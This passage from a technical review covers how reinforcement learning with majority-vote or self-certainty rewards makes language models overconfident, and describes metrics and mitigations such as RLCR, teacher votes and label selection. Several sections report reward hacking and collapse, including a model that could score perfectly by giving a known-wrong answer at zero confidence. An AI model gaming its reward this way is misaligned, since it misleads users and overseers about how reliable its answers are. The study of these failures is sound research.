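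Sumit and colleagues make this correction before they compute anything else. Without it, a change in the model's preference for an answer letter may look like a change in confidence. The correction's weakness is that it depends on the set of test questions and assumes that the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters.

Training may also affect a model's confidence in multiple-choice letters differently from its confidence in answers it writes in its own words. In the version of the loop with one pass and exact sampling, the entropy of the written answers barely changed over five rounds, going from 0.292 to 0.296 nats, but confidence on the multiple-choice test fell to 0.073 below accuracy. A developer who measured only one format would have missed this difference.

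Ties created by rounding distort AUROC. The starting model of Sumit and colleagues gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions. Rounding to five decimal places turns all of these into 1.00000, so they can no longer be ranked. For example, if a right answer's probability is one part in a billion below 1 and a wrong answer's is one part in ten million below 1, the exact values rank the pair correctly, which counts as a full point towards AUROC. The rounded values are tied, which counts as half a point.

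This matters most when researchers compare a model before and after training. A method that only softens the probabilities will break the ties and raise AUROC, even though the model already ranked the questions in that order. Sharpening can create ties and make discrimination look worse than it is. Sumit and colleagues avoided both errors by keeping exact log-probabilities, which left no two questions tied at the start or in the main runs after five rounds.

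Stated confidence also produces ties, and recording more decimal places cannot fix them. Ma and colleagues decided against using it because earlier research had found that models mostly state values between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. A model that uses only those five values will give tied scores to a large share of its answers.

Finally, ECE is never zero in a small sample, even for a perfectly calibrated model. If 300 answers fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has 30, and its accuracy will typically differ from the true value by 6 or 7 percentage points by chance. ECE averages the sizes of these errors regardless of direction, so it comes to about 0.06 or 0.07. That is close to the 0.074 that Sumit and colleagues measured on held-out questions for their starting model, just after calibrating it. Five rounds later, ECE with the same temperature was 0.090, and fitting a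 new temperature with the correct answers lowered it only to 0.089, so ECE showed almost no harm from the drift. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy did detect the drift, because it keeps the sign of each bin's error, which lets chance errors in different bins cancel.

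## Whether training with correct answers causes the same overconfidence

Overconfidence after training with an intrinsic reward could come from the missing ground truth or from reinforcement learning itself. Running the same algorithm with correct answers helps to separate these causes. Training this way also raises confidence, often by more than accuracy justifies, but the few direct comparisons suggest that the drift is worse when majority votes replace the correct answers.

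### Why a right-or-wrong reward ignores doubt

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the confidence a model states doesn't affect its score. Declining to answer also earns 0, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". Damani and colleagues argue that this encourages overconfident guessing.

The reward does act on the probabilities of the answers. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of two-option questions, and option A is right on 70% of them. If the model chooses A with probability $s$, its expected reward is

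$$0.7s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.4s$$

This is highest at $s = 1$. Labelled training therefore pushes the model towards full confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.30, even though every label is correct.

Majority voting leads to the same result if the model starts out favouring A. If it starts out favouring B, it ends with confidence 1.00 and accuracy 0.30, a gap of 0.70. Training with correct answers would have left a gap of 0.30, so the missing ground truth accounts for the other 0.40.

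Labels also sharpen the model more slowly. When the model gives A a probability of 0.6, votes for A raise A's logit by 0.24 on average, while labels that are A on 70% of the questions raise it by only about 0.10.

The example works only if the model cannot tell the questions apart. If the model can learn each training question separately, it can reach both confidence and accuracy of 1 on those questions, which is perfect calibration. The overconfidence then appears only on new questions.

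### What labelled training does to confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and correct answers to mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally sure of every answer. The researchers measured overconfidence by positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE computed only over bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

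The size of this effect is uncertain because the figures are hard to reconcile. Mean confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the PCE, so the starting values of confidence and PCE imply an accuracy of at least 57%. *TTCL* reports 21.7% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark. The confidence and PCE curves may describe different sets of answers, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

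Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that a correctness reward is maximized only when a single response has probability 1. This claim is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same maximum reward. Wrong answers must have zero probability at the optimum, but the probability can be spread over many responses that reach the right answer in different ways.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) reports a similar rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after GRPO training on labelled DAPO data. The average log-probability per token rose for both right and wrong responses, and the difference between them shrank. Adding a small reward for low entropy made both changes larger, and adding a small reward for high entropy made them smaller.

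The smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean worse discrimination, although Jin and colleagues interpret it that way. If the averages for a right and a wrong response go from −0.30 and −0.50 to −0.03 and −0.05, the difference shrinks by 90% but the right response still ranks first. An AUROC would show whether discrimination got worse.

Damani and colleagues measured ECE and AUROC from the confidence Qwen2.5-7B stated. The table shows the model before and after training with a reward of 1 or 0.

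| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Big-Math | Three mathematics datasets | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Big-Math | Five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

ECE fell on the kind of question used in training, where accuracy rose sharply, but increased on other questions. The checkpoints trained with intrinsic rewards showed much the same pattern, with lower ECE on MATH500 and higher ECE on AIME. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports a similar split for labelled training, where ECE averaged over three models fell by 5% on HotpotQA and rose by 9% on other datasets.

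After training on HotpotQA, the model seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE and a Brier score equal to its share of wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.50. The trained model got 37% of its HotpotQA answers wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37.

Part of the increase on other datasets may come from how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. They prompted the untrained model to include it in its response, but asked the trained model for a number only after it had finished responding. When they asked the HotpotQA-trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other datasets was 0.39, about the same as the untrained model's 0.40.

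### The KL penalty and the choice of loss

*CARE-RFT* tested whether a KL penalty limits the overconfidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and correct answers, and measured confidence by agreement among ten samples. They also trained versions with only positive or only negative advantages.

| Advantages used | KL penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.102 |
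| All | No | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.210 |
| All | Yes | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.125 |
| Positive only | No | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.190 |
| Positive only | Yes | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.142 |
| Negative only | No | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.242 |
| Negative only | Yes | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.171 |

When the model was trained on both positive and negative advantages, the penalty prevented most of the rise in ECE but also halved the gain on MATH. Training only on positive advantages made the model overconfident, while training only on negative ones left it unsure even of its correct answers. A higher ECE after labelled training can therefore also reflect underconfidence.

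The higher ECE without the penalty may also reflect lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The TruthfulQA score fell by 0.14, and ECE rose by 0.11. If the model was already overconfident on those questions, the drop in accuracy could explain the whole increase.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO, keeping the training data the same across methods. For classification, they measured confidence as the chosen label's share of the total probability of all valid labels. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" as a share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

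Supervised fine-tuning cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. All three used ground truth, so correct answers are not enough to produce good calibration. The training data included the yes-or-no question, which helps explain the difference. If the model is right on 70% of a group of questions, the supervised loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, whereas a reward for the right reply is highest when the model always says "Yes".

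The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuning repaired existing damage. For tasks with longer answers, Xie and colleagues used the model's own correct solutions as training examples. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with these solutions, but fell to 83.1% with the dataset's solutions.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

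$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. These two results are the two parts of the paper's theorem.

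Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can allow the same strategy even if the reward keeps its correctness term. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, would earn about −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

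RLCR can calibrate the confidence a model states even when agreement among its samples overstates its accuracy. In the group of questions where A is right 70% of the time, the best policy is still to answer A every time, but with a stated confidence of 0.7. Agreement among samples would then be 1.00.

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03 and had 62.1% accuracy. On the six other datasets, ECE was 0.21 and accuracy was 56.2%. After training on mathematics, ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. RLCR had lower ECE than the plain correctness reward in all four comparisons, with the largest difference on HotpotQA.

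Later tests of RLCR were less favourable. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, RLCR cut ECE by 27% on HotpotQA but by only 2% on other datasets, and AUROC fell by about 9% on both. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on DAPO. ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.080 on AMC but only from 0.873 to 0.730 on Natural Questions, so calibration learned on mathematics transferred poorly to factual questions.

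Ma and colleagues also found that RLCR was less accurate than plain GRPO. Their own method matched GRPO and was 4.3% more accurate than RLCR on average over five mathematics benchmarks. They attribute this to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. If a model is overconfident but somewhat more confident when it is right, making right answers more probable also raises its mean confidence, but calibration requires lowering it.

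The formula suggests another cause. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one. At $q = 0.5$ the difference is 1, the same as with the plain reward, but at $q = 0.1$ it is only 0.2. A calibrated model states low confidence on hard problems, so its training pushes it less strongly towards right answers there. The theorem describes only the best final policy, not how quickly training reaches it.

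### Replacing the correct answer with a vote

A developer without labels could try to run RLCR with the model's own majority vote. Then $z$ is 1 if an answer matches the vote, and $m$, the chance of matching it, takes the place of $p$:

$$m^2 - (q-m)^2$$

The best stated confidence is now $m$, the chance of agreeing with the vote, regardless of the chance of being right.

Even for a well-calibrated model, the chance that an answer matches the majority vote can differ from the chance that it is right. Suppose the model gives A with probability 0.6 and is right 60% of the time when it does. An answer of A matches the majority of seven samples, including itself, 82% of the time. This rises to 90% with 31 samples and 96% with 63. When confidence is scored against the vote, the best stated confidence therefore depends on the number of samples, although the model's chance of being right stays at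 60%.

The overconfidence is worse when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because a vote over many samples will nearly always select that answer. The reward then pushes the model towards almost full confidence in it.

Voting also lets the model raise $m$ just by making its samples agree, whereas with labels it can raise $p$ only by finding better answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this substitution under the name Pseudo-RLCR. They also ran RLCR with the benchmarks' correct answers as a reference.

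| Model and test | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: votes | Accuracy: labels | ECE: untrained | ECE: votes | ECE: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 59.4% | 74.4% | 89.4% | 0.383 | 0.158 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 20.4% | 26.7% | 47.9% | 0.739 | 0.595 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 62.8% | 72.5% | 95.9% | 0.338 | 0.249 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 21.7% | 31.3% | 61.7% | 0.753 | 0.450 | 0.074 |

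Training with votes improved calibration on these tests, but far less than training with labels did. The comparison overstates how much labels would help on new questions, because a model trained with the test's answers can learn those answers and which questions it still gets wrong.

Votes helped less on factual questions. Qwen3-4B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.859 to 0.836 on Natural Questions but rose from 0.831 to 0.853 on HotpotQA. The model was right only about 11% of the time on both, so agreement with the vote was a poor indicator of correctness.

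### The two rewards side by side

Wilson and colleagues ran the closest comparison without a calibration term. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with correct answers and once with majority votes. Both runs used the same problems at every step, with 16 samples per problem and no KL penalty.

Agreement among samples rose almost as fast when the model was trained with correct answers as when it was trained with majority votes, and training accuracy was nearly the same for both through step 15. Most of the early rise in agreement therefore did not depend on the lack of ground truth. But the gap between agreement and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 with votes, while it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues attribute this difference to the probability that the vote-trained model assigned to wrong majority answers.

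This gap measures calibration drift imperfectly. It compares the share of the most common answer with the accuracy of single samples, which is usually lower than the accuracy of the most common answer. The gap therefore overstates overconfidence, though the difference between the runs is still informative. The measurements also cover only about 20 steps on training problems, ending long before the collapses seen in longer runs.

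By step 20, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by similar amounts in both runs, 23.7 percentage points when training with votes and 26.2 when training with labels. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose by only 2.6 points in the first run, compared with 9.9 in the second. Training with labels also sharpened the model, but it did more than training with votes to change which answer the model preferred.

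The results for entropy are less consistent. In experiments by He and colleagues with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, entropy fell faster when the model was trained with majority votes than with correct answers. *JURY-RL* (2026) attributes the collapse of entropy under voting to the way GRPO scales advantages, which penalizes a minority answer more as the majority grows. If seven of eight samples agree, for example, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65.

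That scaling alone cannot explain the difference, because labelled GRPO uses it too. The two rewards differ when the majority is wrong. If only the dissenting sample has the right answer, labels give it +2.65 and the others −0.38, which works against the consensus. Labels also give no signal when the samples are all right or all wrong, as they were for 92 of the 256 problems in the first batch that Wilson and colleagues used. Voting often still produced an update on such problems.

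In Wilson's vote-trained run, however, entropy rose sharply after step 15 even as the votes became more concentrated. The collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues examined was an extreme case, producing random text but unanimous answers. Faster loss of entropy is therefore not a reliable sign of greater overconfidence.

No one seems to have published ECE and AUROC on new questions yet for two copies of the same model trained on the same data, one with plain correctness rewards and the other with an intrinsic reward. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a checkpoint trained with correct answers. Adding one would show how much training with labels reduces the remaining overconfidence. The checkpoints would also need similar accuracy, because higher accuracy alone can lower ECE.

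## Changes to training that slow or prevent the drift

Researchers have tried to keep training with intrinsic rewards from collapsing by limiting how much the model trains, taking a richer signal from the model itself, and adding evidence from outside it. They nearly always judge the result by accuracy. The only calibration error reported below was measured on a separate judge, not the trained model. Preventing a collapse removes the worst of the drift, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is widest when accuracy is near zero. But confidence can still rise towards 1 even when accuracy never falls.

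### Fewer questions and fewer steps

The simplest restriction is to train on fewer questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of DAPO that contained 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 questions. Each run lasted 600 steps of 32 questions. The runs with 32 and 128 questions stayed stable, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. When the 32- and 512-question runs were repeated with three random seeds, all the 512-question runs collapsed and none of the 32-question runs did. Repetition can't explain the collapses, because the model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

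He and colleagues suggest that with few questions the model learns isolated answers and leaves its general behaviour alone. In support, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model on the training questions. After 600 steps it was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. (The printed formula is for whole responses, but these values are probably averages per token. Raising one answer's share from 60% to 100% already takes a divergence of at least 0.51 nats per response.)

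This evidence fits the explanation but does not establish it, because a collapse would itself raise the divergence. There may also be a simpler cause. With 32 questions, the samples soon agreed on nearly all of them, and the model stops learning from a question once all eight samples agree. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, so the updates continue.

A model can keep its benchmark accuracy while becoming extremely overconfident on the training questions. In a harsher test, He and colleagues trained on 32 questions for which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, the most common answer was wrong on every question and agreement among samples was approaching 1. Confidence, as measured by agreement, was therefore close to 1 while accuracy was close to 0, which is nearly the largest gap possible.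 The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

In test-time training, a developer trains a model on the same questions it needs to answer. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, the run was stable, and accuracy rose on those questions and on AIME 2024. But agreement among the model's answers also rose on the 40 questions, so agreement would be less useful for finding the ones the model still got wrong.

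The other limit is on the number of training steps. Early stopping depends on detecting the decline in time, and a collapse can be sudden. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 0.0% within 20 steps. The most direct way to detect a decline is to measure accuracy on a small validation set with correct answers. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not the first few points of decline.

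Stopping training when accuracy peaks may leave the model poorly calibrated. If the model starts out calibrated, sharpening opens a gap between its confidence and its accuracy even while accuracy is still rising.

### Two rewards at once

Majority voting and self-certainty fail in different ways, so Joarder and colleagues use both kinds of signal. Each response gets one score for the share of samples with the same final answer, as in EMPO, and another for its self-certainty. The method turns each score into an advantage within the group and averages the two advantages. Adding the raw scores would let self-certainty dominate, because it has no upper limit, while a share cannot exceed 1.

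Suppose three of four responses give answer A, with self-certainty 1.8, 2.0 and 2.0, and the fourth gives answer B with 2.6. Self-certainty alone gives the B response an advantage of +1.67, and the answer shares alone give it −1.73. Averaging the two gives −0.03, so the update barely affects that response. The three A responses have averages of −0.21, +0.12 and +0.12.

The method also adds a penalty to slow the loss of entropy. Entropy falls mainly because training reinforces tokens that are already likely, an effect captured by the covariance in the approximation that *No Free Lunch* uses. For each token, Joarder and colleagues calculate how far its log-probability and its advantage are from their batch averages, then multiply the two differences. They penalise changes in probability for the 2% of tokens with the highest products. The penalty measures change from the model that generated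 the current samples, so it limits each step but not the total change over a run.

They trained four Qwen models on MATH for up to 340 steps, or nearly six passes through the data. The table shows final GSM8K accuracy as a percentage of each run's peak.

| Model | Steps | Ground truth | Self-certainty alone | Both rewards and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 88.9 |
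| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 97.8 |

Further runs with the smallest model isolated the effect of each part of the method. With self-certainty alone, entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats in 60 steps, and responses shrank from about 990 tokens to 100. With answer shares alone, accuracy collapsed by step 140, while entropy and response length rose. With both rewards, training collapsed at about step 240. Only the version with the penalty avoided collapse. Each result comes from a single run, and Joarder and colleagues claim that the method resists collapse, not that it is immune.

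### Votes from a different source

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the majority vote but takes it from a different set of answers. In the first version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The vote on the rephrased question supplies the pseudo-label for the original, and vice versa. This removes the reward for mistakes that depend on the wording. It does little about misconceptions, because a model that calls Mercury the hottest planet will probably also answer "Mercury" when asked which planet has the highest surface temperature.

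The second version takes the vote from a slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher. After each step, the teacher's weights move towards the trained model's, by about 1% of the gap at first and almost nothing by the end. After a run of 300 steps, the starting model would still account for about 23% of the teacher. If the trained model starts answering 0 to everything, it earns little reward until the teacher does the same. The method is a compromise between live votes and the frozen votes that Shafayat and colleagues used to stabilise training.

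A third version combines the teacher with rewritten questions. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the reward | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 26.2% |
| Ground truth | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 44.8% |
| Ordinary majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Vote on the rewritten question | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Teacher's vote | 77.8% | 91.9% |
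| Teacher's vote on the rewritten question | 79.2% | 90.5% |

Much of the GSM8K gain must come from formatting, since the untrained model already solved 71% of the much harder MATH500. On MATH500, the teacher recovered roughly half of the gain that training with ground truth produced.

Training with a teacher was stable on both MATH and DAPO, while rewriting the questions kept training stable only on MATH. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 94.0% on GSM8K when the teacher kept learning, but 88.4% when the teacher was frozen.

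### Choosing among the model's own responses

Other methods change which responses are rewarded. Lu and colleagues, who documented Intuitor's fall to zero accuracy, propose selective internal feedback (SIF). It ranks the tokens of each response from most to least certain and averages self-certainty in ten windows along that ranking. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. SIF ignores very short responses and skips questions on which all the rewards are equal.

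With SIF, a response can no longer earn the reward through a few extremely certain passages alone. At its final checkpoint, Qwen3-1.7B trained with SIF averaged 45.3% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for the best Intuitor checkpoint. This helps developers who have no correct answers to identify the best checkpoint. Simpler changes did not work as well. When Lu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain responses in each group, validation accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%.

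Unlike SIF, *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tries to overturn a majority. It links responses that give the same answer, with stronger links when the reasoning is similar and the token probabilities are high. An iterative procedure then shifts weight towards the group whose members are most strongly linked to each other, and that group's answer becomes the pseudo-label.

All responses start with equal weight, so a large group has a head start. If 8 responses are right and 24 share one wrong answer, the links among the right ones must be

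$$\frac{24-1}{8-1} \approx 3.3$$

times as strong to win. If the right responses are also more confident, this requirement shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\delta/0.25}$, where $\delta$ is the difference in average log-probability per token. With the difference that Mehrish and Vascon measured, about 0.31 nats, the requirement falls to 0.95, so the minority can win with links of ordinary strength. If the wrong responses are more confident by the same amount, it rises to about 11.

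Training may erode this advantage. Jin and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of right and wrong responses moved closer together even with ground-truth rewards. If the difference shrank to a tenth of its starting value, the requirement would return to 2.9. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for ordinary voting.

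*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states of a model's responses, which are the vectors the network computes while generating them. It leaves the reward unchanged but gives more weight to questions whose responses differ in a moderate number of ways, and to responses that vary along the same directions as the others. In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy on mathematics was on average 2.7 points higher than with the best competing label-free methods. Both SpeCal and CoRE use "calibration" to mean this kind of reweighting, not a match between confidence and accuracy.

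### Bonuses for rare answers

An exploration bonus works against agreement directly by rewarding rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large the bonus must be. Suppose seven of eight samples agree, and each response earns its majority-vote reward plus $c$ times the negative logarithm of its answer's share. The dissenter earns $c\log 8$, and each of the others earns $1 + c\log(8/7)$. The dissenter comes out ahead only if

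$$c > \frac{1}{\log 7} \approx 0.51$$

For $G$ samples, the threshold is $1/\log(G-1)$ if the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and about two to three times as high if it is added afterwards.

Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority, because it never changes the order of the answers' probabilities. Such exploration does not produce calibrated confidence either. In one of their models of training, the reward is the chance that another sample agrees, and a second term pulls the probabilities towards a uniform distribution. With ten possible answers and a pull of strength 0.05, the answer that starts out most probable ends up with a probability of about 0.95 from almost every starting point. The strength of the pull thus sets the final confidence, which is the same for an answer that is right 30% of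 the time as for one that is right 90% of the time.

In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, adding a bonus to voting prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right, but single answers were less accurate than with voting alone.

### Identical outputs with different true answers

The result about wrong majorities reflects a limit on every method that uses only the model. Suppose a developer makes two identical copies of a model whose training data ends in 2023, then trains one in June 2024 and the other in August 2024 with the same questions, intrinsic reward and random seed. One question asks who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is.

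Both copies generate the same samples with the same token probabilities and hidden states, so they earn the same rewards, receive the same updates and end up identical. If the trained model answers "Rishi Sunak" with 95% confidence, it is right in June and wrong in August, when Keir Starmer was prime minister. The gap between confidence and accuracy is −0.05 in June and +0.95 in August. A more elaborate vote cannot distinguish the two cases, because its inputs are the same in both.

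An intrinsic reward can't separate correct responses to one mathematics problem from incorrect responses to another if both sets share the features it measures. To favour correct answers, a method must therefore rely on some assumed difference between correct and incorrect responses. Voting relies on the most common answer usually being right. CoRE also relies on the model being more confident when it is right, and rewriting the questions helps only if mistakes depend on the wording.

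Such an assumption can hold for a particular model and subject, and the method can then raise accuracy considerably. But checking whether it holds requires some correct answers, and the assumption may stop holding as the model changes.

A collapse is a large change from the starting model, so a small dataset, a slowly updated teacher or a penalty can slow it by limiting that change, without any information about the truth. At best, this preserves the model's initial calibration, so a model that starts overconfident, as most of the open models in these studies did, stays overconfident.

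### Correct answers for the doubtful questions

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. When they trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with majority voting, accuracy rose and then fell sharply. In a second set of runs, they ignored every question whose majority answer was wrong, and training stayed stable. Wilson and colleagues had found that wrong votes mostly cancel out in the first batch, so the harm probably builds up later, as the model's mistakes become more alike.

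Ignoring the wrong votes requires knowing all the correct answers, so it works as a diagnosis but not as a practical method. Wang and colleagues therefore asked which labels are most worth obtaining. They measured this by the distance between the advantages that a vote produces and those that the correct answer would produce. The table shows this distance for groups of eight samples in which five agree.

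| The eight samples | Distance |
|---|---|
| The five agree on the right answer | 0 |
| The five agree on a wrong answer, and none is right | 2.83 |
| The five agree on a wrong answer, and one is right | 4.88 |
| The five agree on a wrong answer, and the other three are right | 5.66 |

A ground-truth label helps most when the model already produces the right answer but a wrong one gets more votes. If no sample is right, the label only prevents the harmful update, because all eight responses receive a reward of 0.

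The distance is unknown until the developer has the label, so the method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict it from the spread of answers, the response lengths and the hidden states. The first classifier estimates whether the vote is right, and training keeps the votes that look reliable. For the other questions, the second classifier estimates which labels would change the update most. CARE obtains those labels and drops the remaining questions.

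With labels for 20% of the questions, CARE outperformed majority voting on mathematics and logic and came much closer to the results of training with all the labels. In a preliminary comparison with a fixed number of labels, training stayed stable when Wang and colleagues corrected the votes with the largest true distances, but still collapsed when they chose the questions at random. They measured only accuracy, not calibration. A developer would need a separate random sample of labeled questions to measure calibration, because CARE selects questions where it predicts the vote is wrong, and those labels would give a biased estimate.

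### Checking the work

For some tasks, evidence about the right answer is easier to get than a label. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn the calculations in each response into a short Python program. If the program's result matches the response's final answer, the response counts for more in the vote. Suppose six of ten responses give the same wrong answer and the other four give the right one. The wrong answer wins an ordinary vote by 6 to 4. If programs confirm three of the four correct responses and each confirmed response counts as five votes, the right answer wins by 16 to 6.

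The gains over ordinary voting were largest on AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 36.4% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 and from 88.4% to 89.5% on MATH-500. Running code adds evidence that the model's vote lacks, but it checks only the calculation, so a response that misreads the problem and then calculates correctly can still pass.

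In self-verification, the model checks its own answers. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A solution can take a long search to find but only one calculation to check. The model wrote a solution, then judged in a second prompt whether it was correct, and that verdict was its reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others.

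Both models became much more accurate than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, the share of correct verdicts fell as the models began producing wrong answers that their own check accepted. The share then recovered and stayed above 0.5, although that is a low bar for a yes-or-no verdict. The true success rate kept rising throughout, which is encouraging.

Self-verification also assumes that the model checks reliably, since the verdict still comes from the model. This is plausible on Countdown, where the puzzle contains everything needed for the check, but checking an obscure architect's year of death requires the same missing fact as giving it. Whether the assumption held also depended on the model and the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, whereas the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and rose from above 60% to above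 80%.

### A judge calibrated once

A small set of labels can also calibrate a separate model that then scores all the training responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a judge with about 26 billion parameters, which reads a problem and a response and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. The judge answers twice, once with the options in each order, and the method averages the two results to remove any preference for the first or last option. It then rescales the probability using two numbers that were fitted on 1,024 labelled responses from other models and kept fixed during training.

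Training Qwen3-1.7B on MATH for 100 steps with the judge's scores as the reward raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training with the correct answers. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so the judge's scores account for most of the gain. But the run covered less than one pass through the training problems, which is too short to show whether the model would have collapsed later. The judge is also about 15 times the size of the model it trained, and much of the benefit may come from the judge's greater knowledge.

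Agnihotri and Kapoor checked the judge's calibration on the 25,600 responses the model wrote during training. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same model and calibration data but read the probabilities of the option letters directly. The judge became overconfident on hard problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, it gave responses a mean probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 then reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the correct answers.

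A calibrated judge doesn't by itself produce a calibrated model. If the judge correctly assigns probabilities of 0.7 to answer A and 0.3 to answer B, the model gets the most reward by always answering A, as it would with right-or-wrong labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor do not report how confident the trained model became. RLCR avoids this problem for the model's stated confidence by making that confidence part of the reward.

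## Correcting confidence without correct answers

A developer can keep the reward unchanged and rescale the model's confidence after training. This normally requires correct answers, but newer methods use few or none. They work best when training has raised the model's confidence in every answer by a similar proportion and has hardly changed its accuracy. They can't detect whether the answers the model now prefers are right.

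### What one temperature can undo

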